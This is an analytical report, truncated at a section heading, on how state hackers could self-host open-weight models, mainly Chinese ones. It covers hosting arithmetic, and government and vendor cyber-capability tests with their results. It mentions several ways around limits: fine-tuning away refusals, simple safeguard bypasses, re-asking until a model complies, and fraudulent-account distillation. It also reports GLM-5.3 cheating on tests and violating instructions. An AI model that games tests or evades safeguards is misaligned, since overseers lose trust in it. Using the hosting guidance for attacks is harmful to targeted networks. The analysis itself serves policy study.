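# Domestic AI models and computing power available to state hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

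## What it takes to run a capable model without a Western provider

State hacking groups in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have used AI services run by American companies. They reach these services through ordinary customer accounts, and the models run on the companies' servers, so the companies can see their requests and block their access. A group that lost access would depend on the models its government can run at home, on hardware that no American company controls.

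An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train a model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. Using the finished model to get answers, known as inference, takes far less computing power. Both training and inference run best on accelerators, chips for AI work such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend line. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, which lets users host it without the developer's help or knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their flagship models private, so outsiders cannot do this with GPT-6 Astra or Claude. "Operator" below means a person or group that carries out cyber operations for a state, whether inside its services or working for them.

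### Four kinds of denial

Cutting a state off from Western AI can mean closing its accounts with AI providers, refusing to sell it new chips, refusing to rent it computing power abroad, or keeping model weights out of its hands. These measures work at very different speeds. A provider can close an account in a second, and the user immediately loses access. A ban on chip sales takes years to have much effect, because accelerators already in the country keep working. Cutting off rented computing falls between the two. The owner of a data centre in a third country can cut off a remote customer the same day, but the customer may already have copied out whatever it made there. In November 2026, the United States moved to restrict such rentals with a licensing rule aimed at Chinese companies. Model weights can be withheld only until they are published.

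American providers' strongest restrictions are on accounts. By 2025, companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already had no access to Anthropic's commercial services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported at the time that OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, although some users there reach American chatbots through VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from.

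A ban based on location lets a Chinese company sign up through a subsidiary in a permitted country. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed that gap on paper. Since September 2025, the company has refused to serve any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever that organisation operates. Anthropic reasoned that such firms can face legal orders to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also feared distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's outputs. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the policy as the first public move by a major American AI firm to block customers by ownership. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled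 by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the policy could affect.

An ownership rule catches companies that sign contracts in their own names, which operators generally do not do. Stopping someone with a VPN, a foreign phone number and a stolen card depends on how well the provider spots suspicious use. Each account the provider closes delays the operator a little and may reveal something about the operation. Self-hosting avoids both problems, but the operator has to use a weaker model and pay for hardware.

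### Why nobody can recall published weights

A downloaded model is an ordinary set of files. It needs no activation or connection to its maker, and anyone who has it can copy it. The official release of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model from autumn 2026, takes up 510 GB and would fit on a portable drive. The recipient can use a short digital fingerprint of each file to check whether anyone has altered it, and so does not have to trust the courier. Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) describes this check on all 52 files of the release.

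A developer can take down a model's download page and post a safer version, but copies already downloaded don't change. Mistral, a Paris company, found during the preview of Large 4 that the model might make it easier to attack other people's systems, and it plans to tighten the safeguards over the following months. People who host the weights themselves will get those changes only if they download the new version (KIberblick, *Mistral Large 4*, 2026), and state hackers have good reason not to.

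Western companies also publish the weights of large models, as Chinese ones do. Mistral put the weights of Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 29 October 2026. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reported that customers can download Ergo and run it on their own hardware. Amazon tuned Ergo for its own chips, which may make it awkward to run elsewhere at first, while Large 4 comes with instructions for Nvidia hardware.

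Neither the licence for Mistral's Large 4 nor the model's own training is much of a barrier to state hackers. The licence lets anyone use the model internally, alter it and train it further; only companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement. In any case, a licence can be enforced only against people a court can reach. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models, but those refusals come from training, and further training can gradually remove them. *Mistral Large 3*, a review of the company's 2025 model on the Iranian domain rgb.ir, lists as a strength that the model "depends on no country list".

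Tests by Amazon (2026) suggest that an operator who switched from a closed American service to one of these models would lose less than one generation of capability on software tasks, but considerably more on very long tasks. Ergo solved 65% of a set of software tasks that Amazon took from its own business and kept out of the training data. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 85%, but the previous generation of closed models did worse than Ergo, with 55% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 41% for Opus 4.8. On Amazon's tests of very long tasks, Ergo scored 21% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 73%. Working through a foreign network for hours is closer to these long tasks. The figures are a vendor's results for its own product, and Ergo scores slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on one public coding test, DeepSWE. However, the private tests, which do show a gap, are harder to prepare for. The best Chinese open-weight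 models are stronger than Large 4 on most general measures.

### The arithmetic of hosting

Three rules of thumb cover most of what follows in later sections. The first gives the memory that the weights occupy:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually train models with 16 bits for each parameter. Quantization reduces this to eight or four bits, which shrinks the file by half or three quarters but loses some accuracy. The hardware also needs working memory, mostly for a cache of intermediate results on the text so far. Mistral (2024) lists memory requirements of 297 GB at 16 bits and 75 GB at four bits for its old 123-billion-parameter model, Large 2. The weights alone take 246 GB and 62 GB, so adding a fifth to their size is a fair allowance for ordinary use.

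The second rule is about speed. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read through every parameter that takes part. Reading is slower than calculating, so for a single user:

highest speed in tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters

"Active" matters because most large models today are mixtures of experts. They consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. This lets the model run as fast as a much smaller one, but all the experts must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

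The third rule gives the number of arithmetic operations in training:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each prediction. The model uses two of them, a multiplication and an addition, to make the prediction, and the training program uses about four more to work out how to correct it. Inference needs only the first two.

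| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 14 billion | 14 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 675 GB | 338 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 16 billion (output) | 748 GB | 374 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

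The parameter counts for Ministral and Large 3 come from NVIDIA, and those for the DeepSeek model come from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Those for Kimi, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, come from 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The figures in the memory columns come from applying the first rule.

Anyone who can buy a gaming computer can run a small model. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card from 2022, has 24 GB of memory and reads it at about 1,000 GB per second. Ministral 3 14B would need 28 GB at 16 bits, which does not fit. At eight bits it takes 14 GB, or 17 GB with the allowance for working memory, and can write at most about 71 tokens per second (1,000 ÷ 14). At four bits the limit doubles to roughly 143, and more than half the card's memory stays free. A model of this size can translate, draft a phishing message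 or explain a piece of code, but it is far less capable than the models that find new vulnerabilities.

**A large model on one server.** The usual server for hosting large models has eight accelerators. Large 4 at eight bits takes 1,000 GB, or about 1,200 GB with working memory. Eight of Nvidia's H100s, the standard data-centre chip of 2022, have 640 GB, and eight of the later H200s have 1,128 GB, so neither server has enough memory. Eight B300s, from the current generation, have more than 2,000 GB. This agrees with the published advice, reported by KIberblick, to use eight B300s for the standard version and four GB300s for the compressed one. Quantization can also make newer chips unnecessary, since at four bits the model would just about fit in the memory of the H100 server.

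Eight B300s can together read about 64,000 GB from memory per second. Generating each token requires reading the 49 billion active parameters, which take up 49 GB at eight bits each, so one user could get at most about 1,300 tokens per second. Actual speeds are much lower because the chips have to wait for one another and commercial providers share each machine among many customers. KIberblick cites a measurement of 161 tokens per second for Large 4 as a service.

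Buying the server makes little sense for an ordinary customer. If it costs about $400,000, the same money would buy about 190 billion output tokens at Mistral's list price of $2.10 per million, and the server's electricity would be extra. A state that hosts its own model is paying mainly for privacy and for the certainty that nobody will switch it off.

### From one user to a training run

A single patient user can run the model without the server. In December 2026 Axel Labs, a company that sells software for running models privately, filmed the full DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash running on a machine with one RTX 4090 in use. The card held a small part of the model, and the rest, about 468 GiB, was in the main memory of the computer, which had one server processor. The machine generated 6,862 tokens in 92 seconds, including a short wait for the first token, after which it ran at about 79 tokens per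 second.

By the second rule, each token requires reading at least 8 GB, because the model has 16 billion active parameters at about four bits each. A processor of that type reads main memory at about 460 GB per second, which would allow about 58 tokens per second, rather fewer than Axel Labs recorded. But the graphics card reads the weights stored on it twice as fast, and DeepSeek's model comes with a drafting method that lets one pass over the weights produce several tokens. The result is therefore plausible, though it comes from a vendor's demonstration with a single short request, which shows such a setup at its best.

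About a quarter of this model's parameters (196 billion) form a lookup table that can stay on an ordinary disk, because each token needs only a few of its rows. The rest can be compressed to fit in less memory, with some loss of quality. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a guide from Unsloth, a firm that prepares compressed models, puts the memory needed for the rest at about 305 GB at four bits and 128 to 145 GB at one bit. One of the one-bit versions has the same most likely next token as the original 88% of the time. A different token is not always an error, but over a task of many thousands of tokens, these differences leave a lot of room for mistakes.

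**Hundreds of agents.** A serious campaign might run several hundred copies of a model at once, each one an agent that probes a different target. Running the model from main memory is too slow for this. When 300 agents each generate a token, they use different experts, and together they need nearly all of the model. The machine must then read about 300 GB for each round of tokens instead of 8 GB. At 460 GB per second, it completes about one and a half rounds per second, so each agent produces only one or two tokens per second. Eight H100s read about 26,800 GB per second, which gives a ceiling of nearly 90 rounds per second. A real system would reach only a fraction of that but would still be usable.

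The agents' caches also have to fit in the server's memory. DeepSeek-AI reduced the main part of the cache to 890 bytes per token. For 300 agents with 200,000 tokens of history each, that comes to 53 GB, and an H100 server has about 130 GB left after loading the model. The cache design of DeepSeek's first model took 437 times as much memory, so the same agents would have needed 23,000 GB. The new design therefore lets users of the free model run these agents on much less hardware. Serving a whole population takes far more hardware. DeepSeek (2026) invites organisations that want to deploy the model at large scale to get in touch if they have about 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster.

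**Fine-tuning.** An operator may want to train a model further, for example to remove its refusals or teach it the protocols of a particular kind of industrial equipment. By the third rule, further training of the 14-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 8.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a gaming card running at 40% of its rated speed would finish in a day and a half. Large 4 would need 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take eight current accelerators a few hours.

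Memory is the harder part. Ordinary training stores corrections and running averages alongside every parameter, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs about 16,000 GB, or seven to eight B300 servers. Most people instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, so a machine that can run the model can usually adapt it too. Mistral recommends the 8-bit version of Large 3 to users who plan to fine-tune, and that version runs on one server with eight H200s.

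Developers improve a model's performance on long tasks with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Three weeks of this training raised the score of Mistral's Large 4 from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Each attempt is a full agent session, so anyone copying this for hacking needs the capacity to run hundreds of agents, as well as a large supply of practice targets where a computer can check whether an attack succeeded. The targets may be harder to get than the computing capacity.

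**Full training.** DeepSeek-AI trained V4.1-Flash, which has 16 billion active parameters, on 45 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 100,000 times the fine-tuning job for Large 4. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best. At 40% of that, one server with eight H100s would need about 43 years, and 2,000 H100s would need two months. This counts only the final run, not the experiments before it or the reinforcement learning afterwards.

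Mistral needed computing power on a similar scale. Training Large 4 took roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in the company's own data centres, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. A single eight-GPU server of the same generation would need about 80 years. Even a smaller model, with 14 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens of training text, would keep the H100 server busy for eight years. A government that lacks thousands of accelerators in one place, or the engineers to keep them working together, has to build on weights that someone else has published.

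## China's open-weight models

Chinese companies publish the strongest models that anyone can download, so an operator shut out of American services would probably turn to one of theirs, depending on the task. As of December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best overall, GLM-5.3 from the Beijing company Z.ai has the best results on hacking tests, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is much easier to host than Kimi.

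### The models on offer

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and put its weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3, the company's July model, with extensive further training. K3's weights are also public, under a custom licence that lets third parties run the model on their own machines, as TechInformed reported. Even at four bits per weight, K3.1 Pro needs about 1,700 GB of memory, which requires one current-generation Nvidia server or several older ones.

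DeepSeek (2026) lists V4.1-Flash at 552 billion parameters, excluding its lookup table, and reports that this small model outperforms the company's earlier flagship, V4-Pro. In mid-September, DeepSeek began sending all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, and will do so until a larger V4.1-Pro arrives. Anyone who had downloaded V4-Pro could keep using it.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* carries the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use and modification. These permissions matter less to hackers than to a state bank or telecoms company that wants to sell a product built on a Chinese model.

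Alibaba's Qwen family includes models small enough for people with less hardware. The Qwen3 generation of 2025 ranged from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters and was released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Russian developers have built on Qwen models. Alibaba kept the larger Qwen3-Max on its own servers, so outsiders cannot always download a Chinese company's best model.

### Four months behind, or eight

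Estimates of how far these models trail the best American ones vary by a factor of two, even when made in the same month. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That month the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, about eight months behind.

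Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. CAISI used nine benchmarks, some of them not public, which it picked before seeing any results. On public mathematics and science questions, V4 Pro kept up with American models. It scored 97% on one set of competition problems, against 92% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the different benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro did about as well as American models that were two months old. The private tests are more reliable because public questions and their answers circulate on the web and end up in training data.

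To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

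The eight-month figure understates the gap because it counts back to the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score and ignores how far closed models have advanced since. GPT-5.5, released that April, was a big step up. Epoch AI's figures have the same limitation. The average lag was four months, but the average gap in points was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

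One new release can change how far open models trail closed ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the Epoch index. Three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 174. That eight-point increase equals the average gap between open and closed models in the spring.

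Kimi K3.1 Pro looks closer to the frontier than the evidence above suggests. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a command-line test, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Mistral's Large 4 reached 41% on the same test.

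These numbers call for some caution, given V4 Pro's results on private tests. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had a similar launch. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reported that DeepSeek's own scores put the model ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, while early outside evidence pointed to good value for money but no clear lead in ability. Task length also matters. Amazon's Ergo fell much further behind closed models on very long tasks than on ordinary software work. If K3.1 Pro has the same weakness, a general index will not show it.

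### Hacking ability under test

The estimates are closer together for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst could do to ones that required ten years of experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model that was five months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

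AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break through step by step. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model even when it was new. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the skill for the next step or because they lost track of a long task. It treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges.

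Epoch AI keeps a separate index for cyber skills. The newer GLM-5.3 scores highest on it among open-weight models, level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Best available, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
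| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Their first test was ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model must turn a known flaw into a working attack. It earns credit in stages, from crashing the program to running code of its choice on the target, which gives an attacker full control.

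*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3 a score of 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). K3 never reached the last stage, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Even with no successes in 41 tries, K3's true success rate could be as high as about 7%.

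For the second test, the institutes used a range called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven of ten. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this range, in April, so Chinese developers took about three months to produce a model that could complete it, though not reliably.

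Reliability matters more when the target network is closely monitored. If K3 really succeeds one time in ten, an operator who can keep trying has a 90% chance of at least one success after 22 attempts (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Those attempts use only computing time if nobody is watching the network, but a competent security team would probably notice the first few failures, and the operator would lose access.

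**GLM-5.3.** The July results were out of date within weeks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and on 17 September CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). CAISI had judged that GLM-5.2 probably led open-weight models when it came out, though it was weaker than public American models such as Opus 4.8. K3 then overtook GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.3's rating marked the third change of leader that summer.

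Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build complete working exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was evaluating its own product. The study's main finding on capability is consistent with what Epoch AI found using a different method.

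*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. Until then, anyone can study the fix, identify the flaw it repairs, and attack people who still have the old version. GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits on its own for six recent Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A victim would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read their files and steal their saved passwords.

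Attackers can learn roughly where to look from a published fix, so the Firefox result is weak evidence about the ability to find unknown flaws. But state hackers routinely exploit flaws that their targets have not yet patched, and even the poorest of them can afford $1,000.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular recorded GLM-5.3 carrying out successful multistage attacks in some tests and violating its instructions in others. Cheating inflates test scores. In a real operation, a model that ignores its instructions might also do something noisy and expose the operator.

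### From test ranges to real networks

The Last Ones is easier than a real target because the model starts with a foothold inside the network, the designers have built in a route to the end, nobody is defending, and there is no penalty for triggering an alert. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone gave it initial access. Many real organisations have systems like this, but ministries and large banks generally do not.

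AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI plans to test other companies' models later, so it is not yet known how GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro would do. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones in cyber capability by the usual interval, one should solve Zero Energy by about the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that past lags do not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by closed ones.

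In other respects the tests make Chinese models look weaker, compared with American ones, than an operator would find them. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but an operator with an ordinary American account has to work around those safeguards and may lose the account. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the tests. V4 Pro sometimes refused tasks in AISI's tests, mostly in reverse engineering, but complied when asked again a few times. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, as a determined user would by adjusting the tools and prompts or training the model further.

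The open models are also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, one full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An earlier CAISI evaluation had found that DeepSeek's models also cost more than American ones, but by May 2026 V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. A model that is cheap for its developer to serve is usually cheap to self-host.

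Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that it did so partly by removing hacking material from the training data. Leaving skills out of a model is more reliable than training it to refuse, because a clever prompt cannot unlock a skill the model never learned.

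This may not hold determined users back for long. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, and K3's weights are already public without the new restrictions. Writing secure software and attacking it require much of the same knowledge, and Franzen lists software security among K3.1 Pro's strengths. A well-equipped group could also fine-tune the model on hacking data, though at 2.8 trillion parameters that takes a lot of computing hardware. No government test of K3.1 Pro appears to be public yet, so the size of the reduction is unknown. Operators who want a model for hacking can also download GLM-5.3 instead.

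### How much Chinese developers owe to American models

Cutting off accounts with American AI companies could also slow Chinese developers. Some may rely on distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers so that it learns how to break down a problem or use a tool. Getting those answers from a model is far cheaper than hiring experts to write them.

Anthropic made the most detailed public accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed some 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic drew these conclusions from technical traces such as internet addresses, which outsiders cannot easily check, and it has a commercial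 interest in the matter.

DeepSeek has denied a similar charge about its R1 model. When its researchers published the R1 paper in *Nature* in 2025, they told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data would have included some AI-written text. The denial covers only R1 and predates Anthropic's accusation.

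Even if Anthropic is right about every account, copied answers make up a tiny part of what these models learn from. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, about 1,400 times as many. Copied answers can still matter a good deal because developers use them late in training, when a small amount of good material has a large effect on how the model handles real tasks.

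The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on exploits. This is plausible because American companies' safeguards block many requests for working attacks, so a developer copying their models would collect many examples of good programming but few good exploits. Nobody seems to have tested the idea, and K3 may just have had less training on security tasks. Whatever the cause, GLM-5.3 showed a month later that a Chinese developer could build a model that writes exploits.

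Moonshot attributes the improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. This training takes a great deal of computing power, but it can work without a teacher model. A developer that wants a teacher can still use the best open-weight models, including those from Mistral and Amazon. Losing access to Claude and GPT would therefore probably delay Chinese developers somewhat at each new generation, but a shortage of chips would be harder to work around.

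### Beijing's draft export controls

Operators in Russia, Iran and North Korea depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their model weights, and the Chinese government may soon have a formal say in whether they do. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would require companies to get permission before deploying a restricted model abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces without a licence.

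The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, which covers every model described above. It promises simpler licensing for new open-source releases. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026), who follow open models closely, interpret this as automatic approval and consider the alarm over the draft overblown. They also report a view that the draft's real purpose may be to prevent sales like that of the Chinese start-up Manus to a Western company. The ministry says that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim is to prevent misuse.

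Still, even if approval is automatic now, the process gives the ministry a way to refuse exports later. It could approve ordinary models but hold back one with the hacking skills of GLM-5.3's successor, or license a restricted model only to a friendly government. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, a requirement that applies until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

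For foreign hackers, the exception for online services would be a poor substitute for open-weight models. They would have to send their targets and methods to a Chinese company's servers, where Beijing could monitor them or cut off their access, much as American companies can now. Operators working for China would be less affected because export rules do not apply to domestic use.

If China stopped publishing weights altogether, foreign users would keep the models of 2026, but their lag behind the frontier would grow from 4–8 months today to 16–20 months after a year. Before then, they would probably switch to newer models published by Mistral, Amazon and other Western companies.

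## China's chips and computing capacity

Chinese operators who lose their accounts with American AI services can run Chinese models on hardware at home. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that in early 2026 China had access to as much computing power as 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, about a seventh of the world's total. More than a third of China's capacity was in rented data centres abroad. The country also makes its own accelerators, mainly Huawei's Ascend line, but far too few to match Nvidia's output. The shortage holds back companies that train frontier models or serve millions of customers, but a hacking unit needs so little computing power that it would hardly be affected.

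### Counting the chips

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up four sources of supply. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak speed in eight-bit arithmetic by an H100's.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales estimates from company filings |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation based on reported cases |
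| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Makers' reported shipments |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation based on known data centres |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | Sum of the above |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the low ends to the sum of the high ends. If the four errors are independent, they are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so a range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million would be more reasonable.

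**Legal purchases.** Nvidia sold its A100 chip freely in China until the United States restricted it in October 2022. The company then designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, which the United States also banned. The last of these was the H20, which Nvidia sold there until April 2025. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. That figure understates their value for self-hosting, which depends more on memory bandwidth, where the H20 at least matches the H100.

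**Smuggling.** For 2024, ChinaTalk uses an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that gave a range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which picked a random value for each unknown from a plausible range and repeated this 200,000 times. The middle result was 312,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate is not very solid, since it rose 30%, from 240,000, after news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

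*Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a September Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, describes the smuggling of Nvidia's best chips as modest. ChinaTalk's figure is compatible with this. If all the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the figure would amount to about 125,000 chips, less than 3% of what Nvidia sold worldwide that year. They would still have added a good deal to China's stock.

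**Domestic chips.** Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made total, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the stronger 910Cs. Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu, Hygon and several smaller makers supply the rest. Shipments are fairly well documented, but it is less clear whether the chips reach their advertised speeds.

Rented computing is the largest and least certain part of the total. ChinaTalk started from known projects, mainly a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and scaled up the result to account for undiscovered data centres. It argues that long-distance delays make this capacity unsuitable for large training runs, but a reader's objection in the comments seems right. The chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with one another, not with China, so a company can train a model entirely in Johor and copy the finished weights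 home.

The total can be roughly checked against two other figures. A companion article in ChinaTalk estimated the computing power that China's AI companies would need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two estimates were made separately, but they are so uncertain that they could easily agree by luck. The second figure comes from a Chinese government speech, which put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials measured this in 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China. If they used eight-bit arithmetic, it equals only half as many.

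### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

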